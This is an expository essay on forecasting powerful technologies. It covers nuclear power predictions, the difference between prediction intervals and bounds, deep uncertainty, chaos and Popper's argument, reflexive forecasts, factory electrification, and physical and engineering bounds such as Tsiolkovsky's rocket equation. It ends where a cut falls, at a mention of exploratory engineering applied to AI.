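# Predicting the outcomes of powerful technologies: ranges, point forecasts and planning under deep uncertainty

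## What can be predicted about a new technology, and in what form

Technology forecasting means predicting what a new technology will be able to do, when it will arrive and how it will change the society that adopts it. Governments, companies and researchers rely on these forecasts when they fund research, write regulation or build things meant to last for decades. Because forecasters have often got the details of important technologies badly wrong, many analysts aim only to rule out some futures, show that others are possible, and plan for what remains.

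A 1940 forecast about nuclear power shows how difficult it is to predict what a new technology will do. That July, R. M. Langer, a Caltech physicist, told readers of the magazine *Collier's* how uranium-235, the readily fissionable form, would change their lives. As *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) recounts, he predicted that each household would draw heat, light and power from its own uranium supply. A nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would drive the family car, which would mostly stand idle because families would travel by nuclear rocket. Class, privilege, cities and nations would disappear. Langer also thought the fuel would be too cheap to be worth charging for, according to Ptak (2015), a bookseller who writes on the history of science. Nobody had yet run a reactor, and Langer admitted that engineers had worked out none of this, but he called the remaining problems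 "difficulties of detail".

### Capability, timing and social effect

Langer claimed that a reactor could shrink to the size of a typewriter (capability), that this would happen "in our own time" (timing), and that it would bring the end of classes and nations (social effect). A forecaster can be right about one of these kinds of claim and wrong about the others.

The *General Summary* of the Smyth Report, the United States government's 1945 public account of the wartime bomb project, describes a committee that collected ideas for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The people it consulted generally agreed that a great industry might arise but disagreed about how fast it would grow. The report predicted that nuclear cars were no immediate prospect, but that nuclear power "for special purposes" had a good probability of arriving within ten years. That forecast held, as the submarine *Nautilus*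 went to sea on nuclear power in January 1955.

Two other informed estimates from the same months differed by a factor of about fifty on how long atomic cars would take. In August 1945 Sir George Thomson, who had led British scientists working on the bomb, did not expect atomic cars or aeroplanes for about a century, according to a newspaper report headed *Atomic Force*. Four months after the bombings J. T. Thornber, another British wartime researcher, saw no technical reason why an atomic car could not be running within two years. *Autocar*, which published his remarks, also reported him as saying, at second hand, that J. Robert Oppenheimer expected an American atomic locomotive by then.

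A technology's social effects are harder still to predict, even after the engineering is finished. In 1974, when nuclear power stations were an established product, experts expected some 4,000 of them in the United States by the end of the century. Brown and Duguid put the actual number at around 100. They blame forces outside the technology: military interests, tight budgets, protest, regulation, and the coal and gas producers who stood to lose. The Channel Tunnel is a plainer case, since nobody doubted that trains could run through it. Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, report that the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted twenty years after it opened in 1994. Most forecasters had left out low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry operators.

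### Six forms of prediction

A prediction can take several forms, which commit the forecaster to different things. The examples here all predict the world's nuclear generating capacity in 2050. At the end of 2025, the world had 413 working reactors with a total capacity of 377.1 gigawatts of electricity (GWe), according to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) figures in nettg.pl's *Elektrownie jądrowe wyprodukowały w ub.r,. 2689,1 TWh energii elektrycznej*. The scenario figures in the table below are the IAEA's, and the other numbers are invented to illustrate each form.

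| Form | What the forecaster commits to | Capacity in 2050 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | One value | 750 GWe | A large miss |
| Prediction interval | Two values, with a stated probability that the outcome falls between them | 90% probability of 500 to 1,100 GWe | Over many such intervals, misses much more or less often than one time in ten |
| Full probability distribution | A probability for every possible value | 5% below 500; 45% from 500 to 750; 45% from 750 to 1,100; 5% above 1,100 | Over many forecasts, frequencies that differ from the stated probabilities |
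| Bound | A limit beyond which outcomes are impossible, or a level that is at least possible, on stated assumptions | At most 1,377 GWe, if builders never add more than 40 GWe a year | A single outcome beyond the limit |
| Outcome range | Everything that nobody has been able to rule out | 0 to 1,377 GWe | A single outcome outside it |
| Scenario | What follows if certain assumptions hold, with no probability attached | 641 GWe (low case) or 1,045 GWe (high case) | The assumptions hold and the outcome is different |

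The upper bound adds 40 GWe a year for 25 years to the present 377 GWe and assumes no closures. The IAEA's high case has 1,017 GWe of new capacity by 2060, an average of about 29 GWe a year. The distribution is the most informative of the six. A reader can get the interval from it by cutting 5% from each end, and can use the middle value, 750 GWe, as a point forecast, but cannot recover the distribution from the interval alone.

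Readers often confuse intervals with bounds because both are given as one or two limiting numbers. A forecaster who gives an interval states how likely the outcome is to fall inside it, while one who gives a bound claims that outcomes beyond it will not happen. Suppose capacity in 2050 turns out to be 1,200 GWe. That is outside the 90% interval, but the forecaster allowed a 5% chance of a result that high and may still be well calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of his 90% intervals contain the outcome. The bound still holds at 1,200 GWe. At 1,500 GWe it would be false, and the fault would have to lie in the assumption about building rates, because the rest of the calculation is addition. Widening the interval to 99.9% would not make it a bound, because there would still be no reason given why the excluded outcomes cannot occur.

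Marchau and colleagues define a scenario as a plausible description of what can happen, so it is a mistake to assume that a low case and a high case enclose every possible outcome. The IAEA's low case assumes that current market, technology and policy trends largely continue, as Sky News Arabia's *هل تشعل طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي سباق المفاعلات النووية؟* explains. The outcome could fall below that case if the world turned against nuclear power after a bad accident. The cases can also change from one outlook to the next. In the IAEA's previous outlook, small modular reactors, generally units of up to 300 megawatts, had a 5% share in the low case and 24% in the high case. A year later, their shares of new capacity were 23% and 28%. The new high figure is above the old range, though some of the change may come from extending the horizon to 2060.

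The International Energy Agency (IEA), a separate body, has 825 GW in 2050 under policies already in force and 886 GW under policies that include formal proposals. It stresses that neither figure is a forecast, according to Investing News Network's *IEA Boosts Nuclear Outlook Amid Hormuz Energy Shock* (2026). Someone who took the two figures for an outcome range would conclude that nuclear capacity a quarter of a century ahead is known to within about 7%. The IAEA's two cases for the same year are 404 GWe apart. (The agencies' totals are not directly comparable, since they also start from different figures for present capacity.)

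News coverage can reduce even a well-made range to one number. The titles of Associated Press' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (2026) and Hunt's *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (2026) are both based on the IAEA's high case. In the low case, nuclear capacity would not quite double.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

What is known determines which of these forms a forecaster can honestly use. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can calculate, as an insurer does from records of thousands of past house fires, from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can attach a well-founded probability. Langer had no such records of household reactors succeeding or failing.

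Deep uncertainty is a wider idea than Knight's distinction, which concerns only probabilities. Marchau and colleagues, following Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, define it as a situation in which experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model that links actions to consequences, the probabilities, and the value of the outcomes. Two people could agree on every fact about Langer's world without cities, for example, and still disagree about whether anyone should want to live in it.

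Between complete certainty and total ignorance Marchau and colleagues place four levels of uncertainty, and each goes with a different form of prediction:

- **Level 1.** The future is clear enough for a point estimate, as with mail delivery.
- **Level 2.** Probabilities are available, and the analyst can give an interval. Choosing a supermarket queue is their example.
- **Level 3.** There are a few plausible futures without probabilities, and so a limited range of outcomes. People who keep an umbrella in the car are dealing with uncertainty of this kind.
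- **Level 4.** This is deep uncertainty. At level 4a analysts can still bound the future around many plausible possibilities, which leaves a wide range. At level 4b they know only that they do not know.

Different aspects of a single technology can fall at different levels. In 1945 physicists could calculate how much energy a kilogram of uranium would yield, but people disagreed about how the industry would grow and knew almost nothing about how it would affect society. People can also disagree about which level applies. Many climate researchers hold that nobody can derive reliable probabilities for future climates. Others reply that if experts decline to give probabilities, people who know less will supply their own.

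### The argument for ranges

The case for aiming at ranges has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can predict in detail what consequences a transformative technology will have.
2. Analysts can nevertheless exclude some outcomes and show that others are possible.
3. People can make good decisions on knowledge of this kind.
4. A range of outcomes is therefore the realistic target of foresight.

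In *The Future of Atomic Energy*, the physicist Enrico Fermi (1946) gave examples of the first two. He thought it impossible to list even most of the uses of atomic energy, just as it would have been impossible a century earlier to guess how electricity would develop. But he concluded that one widely publicised use, a power unit light enough for a car or an ordinary aeroplane, did not appear possible, and that a large locomotive might be the smallest vehicle to carry one. A running reactor emits neutrons and gamma rays that would quickly kill anyone who came near it unshielded, and stopping them takes heavy shielding, such as several feet of concrete. This bound rests on two explicit assumptions, that people must be close to the machine and that only heavy material can protect them.

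Two air forces explored the limits of nuclear-powered flight. Physics World's *nuclear powered transport how far can it take us* reports that the United States Air Force flew a B-36 bomber 47 times between 1955 and 1957 with a working reactor of about 18 tons on board, though the reactor never powered the aircraft. A Soviet project to adapt a Tupolev bomber ended because of the danger to the crew and the difficulty of shielding them.

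Strong evidence against the claim that details escape prediction would be a long record of forecasts that named particular uses, dates and effects before a technology spread, and did clearly better than a simple rule such as extending the current trend. Single successes are weak evidence, because among thousands of predictions a few will come true. Successful predictions are also often right only in outline. Fermi correctly guessed that in twenty or thirty years large central plants would generate electricity, but he also imagined them supplying plutonium to many small power stations, and no such system emerged. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology*, Healy refines the claim by arguing that more knowledge can reduce the number of unanticipated consequences but cannot eliminate them. For example, the engineers of a coastal nuclear plant will expect it to warm the sea, but they may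 not expect a new predator to evolve in the warm water and destroy the native fish.

The second premise would be weakened if carefully reasoned exclusions failed about as often as ordinary forecasts, or if they held only because they excluded things nobody expected. Fermi's exclusion ruled out something that some people did expect. A 1945 book had assured readers that carmakers would have to replace 30 million registered cars with atomic ones within a few years. But such bounds can't always be found. Many scientists on the bomb project at first hoped to find some principle that made the weapon impossible, and the Smyth Report describes how they lost that hope.

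It can also be hard to tell a bound from confident pessimism. Brown and Duguid, who were perceptive about Langer, wrote in 2001 that the chatty manner of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, was still "well beyond machines". They argued chiefly that machines lacked a social life and could not learn in any significant way, but they could point to no physical limit comparable to the weight of a shield. Little more than twenty years later, open-ended conversation with a computer was an everyday experience. A defender of the second premise will say that theirs was never a bound, but that reply is fair only if one can tell bounds from pessimism before the outcome is known.

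Much of the advocacy for the third premise, that people can decide well without a single forecast, comes from those who develop methods for doing so. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that tools built on prediction can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions where uncertainty is deep. He is also a leading proponent of robust decision making, a planning method that looks for options which do acceptably well across many futures. Marchau and colleagues make a more modest claim. They argue that such methods are worth the effort when the uncertainty is deep, the options are many and the system is complex, but add little to the usual practice of predicting and then acting when uncertainty is well characterised or the options are few. It would be strong evidence against the premise if, on problems that meet all three conditions,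 planners who trusted a single best forecast did as well as planners who worked from a range. A range would also be useless to planners if it were so wide that every option looked equally good.

The conclusion does not settle whether to press on with a technology or hold back. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, is agnostic about where AI will lead and still argues for going ahead. The conclusion could also be false even if all three premises are true. If forecasters can produce well-calibrated probability distributions for the questions that matter, they can give both a range and the relative likelihood of the outcomes within it, so aiming only for a range would be too modest.

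## Why the consequences of a technology resist precise prediction

Whether forecasters could ever give reliable probabilities for a new technology's effects depends on why they are uncertain now. They can reduce some of their uncertainty by measuring more, building a prototype or waiting a year. The rest is irreducible, meaning that no amount of data or intelligence would remove it before the event. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, counts how other people will respond to present conditions as irreducible, but thinks that better data and tools can deal with some other kinds of uncertainty. Four mechanisms make consequences much harder to predict: chaos, the growth of knowledge, the effect of forecasts on the people who read them, and the way inventions combine with each other and with their users' habits.

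### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses the game to show that this limits even a predictor of unlimited intelligence. Heninger wrote it for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

His pinball table is flat and frictionless, with three identical round disks at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The ball keeps a constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disk. All the rules are known, and anyone with a ruler and compass could draw the path of a perfectly aimed ball. But nobody can aim perfectly, and each bounce magnifies the error:

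1. A ball travels towards a disk of radius R, off-centre by a distance b. It hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ.
2. A second ball on a parallel path is off-centre by a tiny extra distance, db. It hits a slightly different part of the curve, where the angle differs by dθ = db / (R cos θ).
3. Each ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two paths now diverge by 2dθ.
4. The next disk is at least a distance L away. By the time the balls reach it they are at least 2L × dθ apart. Because cos θ is never more than 1, that is at least (2L/R) × db.

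Heninger takes R as 2 cm and L as 5 cm, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If the launch is accurate to 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, the error is at least 0.04 mm after eight bounces, 1 mm after ten and 2.4 cm after twelve. That last error is larger than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre could miss the disk entirely.

Better equipment helps little, because predicting each extra bounce requires five times the precision. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict only its first three or four bounces. Making the launch a million times more precise would add only eight or nine bounces. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call this a logarithmic return on reducing the initial uncertainty.

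The figure of twelve bounces is less certain than the reasoning behind it. Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents a player from setting the ball's starting position more precisely than an atom's width, but the principle is much less strict for heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre a second, it would allow a starting error roughly ten million times smaller than an atom. By Heninger's arithmetic, that extra precision would add only about ten bounces. Heat, which keeps the atoms of the ball and the disks moving, would also limit a player's precision long before the uncertainty principle did.

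Heninger and Johnson point out that one can still predict the statistics of a relatively simple chaotic system's motion, even when the motion itself is unpredictable. They wrote in 2023 that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical climate records for the same place give a better guess. A farmer can learn from those records how often it rains at a given time of year, but not whether it will rain on a particular day three months ahead. Statistical prediction fails when the statistics themselves change unpredictably (non-stationary chaos) or when the system can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts (multistable chaos).

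Heninger also concludes that where nobody can predict, nobody can plan a strategy that works consistently. Critics have replied that controlling something is different from predicting it. Heninger himself describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that returns it to them. This keeps it away from the disks, so the players never need to predict the ball's path twelve bounces ahead. Engineers do something similar when they design a machine so that small disturbances die away. This is one reason it is easier to predict what a machine will do than what will happen to the society that adopts it.

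The chaos argument is much weaker for societies than for pinball. Heninger and Johnson admit that it is harder to prove anything about messier systems, and they leave open whether chaos in single nerve cells affects the behaviour of a whole brain. Small accidents plausibly decide which inventor meets which investor, and those meetings may have large consequences. But nobody has measured how fast the resulting prediction errors grow, or whether larger forces such as prices and laws cancel them out.

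### The growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had a logical proof that nobody can predict the course of history. His target was historicism, his name for theories that claim to find laws of historical development and to predict the next stage from them, Marxism above all. He outlined the proof in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes. In paraphrase, it runs:

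1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development that would serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Historicism therefore has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

Few people would dispute that knowledge influences history, especially where technology is concerned, so the argument depends on the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. Popper's short defence was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A physicist who could have described nuclear fission in 1930, with good reasons for believing in it, would have discovered it eight years early. Popper accepted that this was not a proof. He said he had one elsewhere, and he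 published it in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. It was meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short defence is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows it now, but it doesn't follow that there is any such knowledge. A professor might tell his class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. The reason he gives is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

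The objection succeeds against a claim of logical proof but makes little practical difference. The same article concedes that past generations failed to anticipate an enormous amount of later knowledge, and its author would bet on this happening again. Popper's claim is more convincing as a generalisation from that experience than as a logical proof.

A more useful objection for forecasters is that people can sometimes predict the outline of future knowledge without its content. Mises Wire mentions, without pursuing the point, that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television although they had no idea how to build a set. Trends are another example. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They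 rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, the observed regularities by which AI models improve as developers use more computing power and data, and a low one to predictions of specific dates. (The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, and not how accurately they predict a date.)

A forecaster may be able to predict how fast a field will advance but not what it will discover. A forecast of speed is useful only up to a point, because a discovery can change the trend. A new method may speed up progress, or an unforeseen obstacle may slow it. Sarma and colleagues warn that scaling laws may break down if developers change their models' architecture or training methods.

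Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, which is a narrower claim than the phrase "the future course of history" suggests. Economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. He also held that scientific laws can exclude some events but cannot narrow the possibilities to one, which is close to the case for forecasting ranges. Future physicists will presumably still accept most of today's physics, and forecasters can use that part now.

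### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast about a technology can change the outcome, an effect called reflexivity. Investors, regulators and competitors read the forecast, and what they do next may make it come true or prevent it. By contrast, publishing the date of an eclipse does not change when the eclipse happens.

Moore's Law is the standard example of a forecast that helped to fulfil itself. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, which he eventually put at about two years. In 1996 he said the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not stay close to the curve. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the Semiconductor Industry Association used the law as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, which let chipmakers,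 investors and governments coordinate their long-term plans. The trend held for decades partly because an entire industry was working to keep it going, which complicates its use as evidence that trends in knowledge are predictable. Belief alone would not have been enough, since a forecast of thousandfold improvement every year would have failed however many companies believed it.

A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. After British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production. Some damage had already happened, but the cuts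 prevented the far greater losses that continued growth in CFC use would have caused. The warning was useful because people acted on it. It was right about what would happen if they kept releasing the gases, although it would have been wrong as an unconditional forecast.

Even the direction of a forecast's effect can be uncertain. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts of AI attract money and talent and signal that regulation is urgent. They say such forecasts may accelerate development, but warn that they may also lead regulators to change its course. Pessimistic forecasts may slow the field by reducing investment. Forecasters and AI companies also move in the same social circles, so their errors may be correlated and reinforce each other.

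A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can sometimes allow for their reaction. Suppose a new kind of machine would cause 90 accidents a year if nobody published a forecast, and that for every two accidents in a published forecast, owners take enough extra care to prevent one. If the forecaster publishes 90, there will be 45 accidents. If she publishes 45, there will be 67 or 68. But if she publishes 60, owners will prevent 30 accidents, and 60 will happen. The correct forecast f satisfies f = 90 − f/2, and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

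Some problems have no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays true once people react to it. Suppose the machine is certain to cause a disaster unless the government bans it, and the government will ban it only if experts predict a disaster. Whether the experts predict disaster or safety, the government's response will make the forecast false. In principle, they could avoid this by predicting what would happen both with and without a ban, and either telling the government privately or publishing both predictions. In practice, the harder problem is that nobody knows exactly how people will react. Surveys and experience of earlier warnings can reduce that uncertainty but can't remove it, since people may react differently once they know that forecasters are allowing for their reactions.

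### Combination and use

A technology's effects also depend on other inventions and on what people decide to do with it. The electrification of American factories shows why electricity was a good example of an unpredictable technology for Fermi to use.

Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, mainly to sell electric light. A typical factory then ran on a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shaft to the machines below. To run one machine, the owner had to turn the whole shaft. Machines stood where the shaft could reach them, and many factories had several storeys, which kept the shafts shorter.

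Many of the first factory owners to switch to electricity replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the work changed little. The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on one floor, in lighter buildings with skylights, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

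Electricity took about forty years to bring a big improvement in American manufacturing productivity. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to supply half. Sarma and colleagues, citing the economic historian Paul David, note that electricity produced no measurable productivity gains for decades after its introduction. The big improvement in American manufacturing came in the 1920s.

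Most of the delay had little to do with the electric motor itself. Power became cheap only after engineers had developed large steam turbines and long-distance transmission lines. Many owners had sound old buildings full of working shafts and saw no reason to scrap them. Architects and engineers had to learn to design the new kind of factory. Carmakers were combining electric power with interchangeable parts, and in 1913 Henry Ford began assembling cars on a moving line, which only made sense if the machines stood in the order of the work. Cheap cars and lorries then made it easier to build on the edge of a city, where there was room for a one-storey plant. To predict the factories of 1925 from Edison's lamps, a forecaster would have had to foresee all of this, including when thousands of owners would decide to replace their buildings.

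Economists call the general pattern a productivity J-curve. Companies that adopt a widely useful technology must first spend time and money on training, reorganisation and new equipment. Measured productivity may stagnate or fall while they do so, and it rises later, when the investment pays off. Forecasters can therefore predict a delay, even if they can't say how long it will last or what companies will invent in the meantime. But it is uncertain how far the pattern will apply to new cases. Sarma and colleagues report the argument that highly capable AI could solve many of the problems of its own introduction and so spread much faster than electricity did.

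Users also make a technology's consequences harder to predict. Andrews draws on research that treats any everyday practice as a combination of a technology, the skills and rules for using it, and the meaning people attach to it. A driver who switches to an electric car has to learn to manage its limited range and may have to rethink what makes a car prestigious. Researchers who study such practices therefore expect people to adopt new technologies more slowly than a simple comparison of old and new machines would suggest. The consequences can also be worse than delay. Andrews cites a hospital where patient deaths rose significantly after it introduced a computerised system for doctors' orders to reduce medical errors. The system did not perform in real conditions as its designers had expected.

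A realistic trial with the doctors and nurses who would use such a system might well reveal a problem of that kind, so part of this uncertainty can be reduced. Andrews recommends building in opportunities to observe and test early in deployment. But a small trial can't reveal effects that appear only when millions of people have the technology, or that depend on something not yet invented. For example, a trial of a single electric motor in 1890 would not have revealed the one-storey car plant.

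### What each mechanism hides

The four mechanisms hide different features of an outcome:

| Mechanism | What it hides | What forecasters may still predict |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | The exact course of events beyond a short horizon | Averages and frequencies, if these are stable |
| Growth of knowledge | The content of discoveries, and changes of pace that depend on it | Trends while they last, and whatever follows from laws already known |
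| Reflexivity | How far people will change the outcome in response to a forecast | What would happen under a stated reaction, or with none |
| Combination and use | Which uses will matter, who will gain or lose, and how long it will take | What the device can do by itself, and that large effects will probably need other investments first |

A forecaster may therefore be able to predict a general result without predicting the steps that lead to it, much as a chess fan can expect the stronger player to win without knowing the moves. The four mechanisms also have little effect on limits set by well-tested physical laws. Fermi's limit on nuclear vehicles, for example, did not depend on who would design the first one, how the public would react to his article or what people would use reactors for.

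## Five ways to put bounds on what a technology will do

Fermi's limit on nuclear vehicles came from physics. Forecasters can also get bounds from a design that nobody can build yet, from a comparison with a less capable system, from incomplete records, or from knowing a system's skill and goal. These methods support different kinds of claims, and their assumptions fail in different ways.

### Physical law as an upper bound

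In 1865 the novelist Jules Verne sent travellers to the Moon from a giant cannon. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, calculated in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903) what such a launch would do to them:

1. A shell that is to rise to a height h must leave the barrel at a speed V, where V² = 2gh and g is the acceleration due to gravity.
2. To reach that speed within a barrel of length L, the shell must accelerate at V²/2L, which equals g × h/L.
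3. The passengers also feel their ordinary weight, so everything in the shell becomes h/L + 1 times as heavy as usual.

Tsiolkovsky imagined a barrel 300 metres tall, the height of the Eiffel Tower, firing a shell 300 km up. The shell's contents would weigh 1,001 times as much as normal for about a quarter of a second.

The same formula gives an upper bound on how high any cannon can send people. If people can survive ten times their normal weight, the shell can rise at most nine times the length of the barrel, which is 2.7 km for Tsiolkovsky's gun. Sending people to 300 km would take a barrel about 33 km long. Better explosives or stronger steel would not help. The calculation already assumes a perfectly even push, the gentlest way to reach a given speed, and it ignores air resistance, which would only reduce the height. An upper bound is safest when, as here, every simplification favours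 the technology.

The bound excludes the cannon but not space travel, because a rocket can keep accelerating for minutes after it leaves the ground. Tsiolkovsky also found a limit on the speed of a rocket's exhaust. Hydrogen and oxygen release 3,825 kilocalories, or about 16 million joules, for each kilogram of water they form. If all that energy went into the motion of the exhaust, the exhaust would travel at √(2 × 16,000,000), or about 5,700 metres per second. Energy is conserved, so the exhaust of a rocket powered only by this reaction can't go faster than that.

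Tsiolkovsky treated 5,700 metres per second as the provisional limit for every chemical fuel because he knew of no reaction that released more energy per kilogram of product. That part of the bound rests on a survey of known chemistry, which is weaker support than conservation of energy. Burning beryllium releases about 50% more energy per kilogram of product, but the product is solid at ordinary temperatures and so makes a poor exhaust. He rejected silicon for the same reason.

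People disagree about how far such limits would bind inventors much cleverer than any human. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes arguments on both sides. One is that chemists know their subject well enough to be sure that no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The other is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the powers of the twentieth, and it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to have found the true laws of nature. The history of gold-making gives some support to each side. Physicists have turned lead into gold in a particle accelerator, which few critics of alchemy would have expected, but they did it by changing atomic nuclei, so the chemists' claim about ordinary reagents still holds.

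A more practical weakness is that physical limits are often far above anything engineers will build soon. Edge's *Drexler's Law* states the engineer K. Eric Drexler's maxim that physical technology evolves toward the limits set by physical law. Even if he is right, a planner can't tell from the maxim how close to those limits engineers will be in ten years.

### Exploratory engineering as a lower bound

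Describing one design that would work is enough to show that something is possible. Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, calls this exploratory engineering. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, such a design leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering. The design sets a lower bound on what later engineers will be able to do, since they may find something better.

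Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler's example of the rocket. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the expertise or metalworking techniques to build large aerospace vehicles. But engineers understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures reasonably well. Those who studied the matter were therefore confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

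The central equation is in Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper. In modern notation, and ignoring gravity and air, he derived it as follows:

1. A rocket of mass m throws out a small mass dm at a speed u relative to itself. Total momentum stays the same, so the rocket's speed rises by dv = u × dm/m.
2. Each kilogram of exhaust adds more speed as the rocket gets lighter. Adding up all these gains, from the full mass m₀ to the empty mass m₁, gives v = u × ln(m₀/m₁), where ln is the natural logarithm.
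3. To reach a speed v, the rocket therefore needs a mass ratio m₀/m₁ of e^(v/u), where e is about 2.718.

A rocket has to supply about 9.4 km/s to reach a low orbit. Roughly 8 km/s of this is the orbital speed, which ESA (2003), the European Space Agency, credits Tsiolkovsky with calculating first. The rest makes up for gravity and air resistance during the climb. With typical exhaust speeds, the equation gives these mass ratios:

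| Propellant | Exhaust speed | Mass ratio for 9.4 km/s | Share of launch mass that is not propellant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen, with no energy lost | 5.7 km/s | 5.2 | 19% |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, in a good modern engine | 4.4 km/s | 8.5 | 12% |
| Kerosene and oxygen, in a 1950s engine | 3.0 km/s | 23 | 4% |
| Gunpowder | 1.0 km/s | 12,000 | 0.008% |

A gunpowder rocket would have to weigh 12,000 tonnes at launch to have one tonne left at the end of its burn, including the casing that had held the powder. EBSCO's *Tsiolkovsky Proposes Using Liquid Oxygen for Space Travel* recounts that Tsiolkovsky concluded black powder could not carry a rocket into space. Hydrogen's exhaust is only 4.4 times as fast as gunpowder's, but the hydrogen rocket can be about 1,400 times lighter at launch, because the ratio of launch mass to final mass grows exponentially with the speed the rocket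 must gain divided by its exhaust speed.

Tsiolkovsky's examples used the ideal exhaust speed of 5.7 km/s. That is the right figure for an upper bound, but a claim that something is possible should rest on unfavourable assumptions. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay on the same method, describes assumptions about future technology and economic trends that are usually conservative for this reason. Tsiolkovsky's conclusion still holds at 4.4 km/s, but only 12% of the launch mass is then left for tanks, engines and cargo, which is very little for a single rocket. Engineers solve this by dropping empty tanks and engines on the way up. The speeds gained by successive stages add up, so their mass ratios multiply, and two stages with a ratio of 2.9 each can reach the same speed as one rocket with a ratio of 8.5. Tsiolkovsky did not publish his main work on staging until 1929. In 1903 he admitted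 that he was often guessing and that the problem needed a thousand times more work than he had done.

Exploratory engineering can be right about what is possible even when later engineers choose a different design. Tsiolkovsky proposed hydrogen as a fuel but allowed that oil might replace it, and the rocket that launched the first satellite in 1957 burned kerosene. His main point, that some rocket of this kind could work, was still correct.

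One objection is that people pick out such successes afterwards. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, cites Tsiolkovsky's work, published 41 years before a rocket first reached space. It also cites Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed about 19 years ahead of time that three satellites, each fixed above a point on the equator, could relay radio, television and telephone signals around most of the world. Epoch acknowledges that it selected these examples to illustrate its point, and that the record might look much less impressive if all the failures were included.

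The objection does not apply to the rocket equation, which anyone can check. But every exploratory design also assumes that its author has left out nothing important, and that is much harder to check. It would help to know how often such designs fail. To find out, someone would have to collect all the designs of this kind published before a certain date, including the forgotten ones, and see how many had worked. Even then, failures would be hard to count, because a design that nobody had built might be impossible or merely too expensive.

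Drexler's own proposal, atomically precise manufacturing, is still in this position. He argues that arrays of tiny machines could build large objects with every atom in its intended place, though he told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that he does not claim they could build every possible object. In a 2013 article for the Oxford Martin School, he wrote that the physical principles were clear, that preliminary assessments such as the US National Academy of Sciences' were favourable, and that the greatest challenges were institutional and informational. The Academy's 2006 review was more guarded. It accepted that theoretical calculations were possible, but found that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach. Rocket engineers had to estimate the weight of aluminium tanks, which resembled things they had already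 built, whereas Drexler has to estimate the performance of machines that have few precedents outside living cells.

### What a less capable system could already do

In 2014, Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard proposed applying exploratory engineering to AI. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says they did so because the usual tools of AI safety, formal methods and testing, apply only to systems that already exist and so can't be used to anticipate future ones. If a future AI is too advanced for anyone to model, as it may be, a forecaster can work with a less capable system and argue from dominance, meaning that a system with all the weaker one's abilities could build anything the weaker one could.

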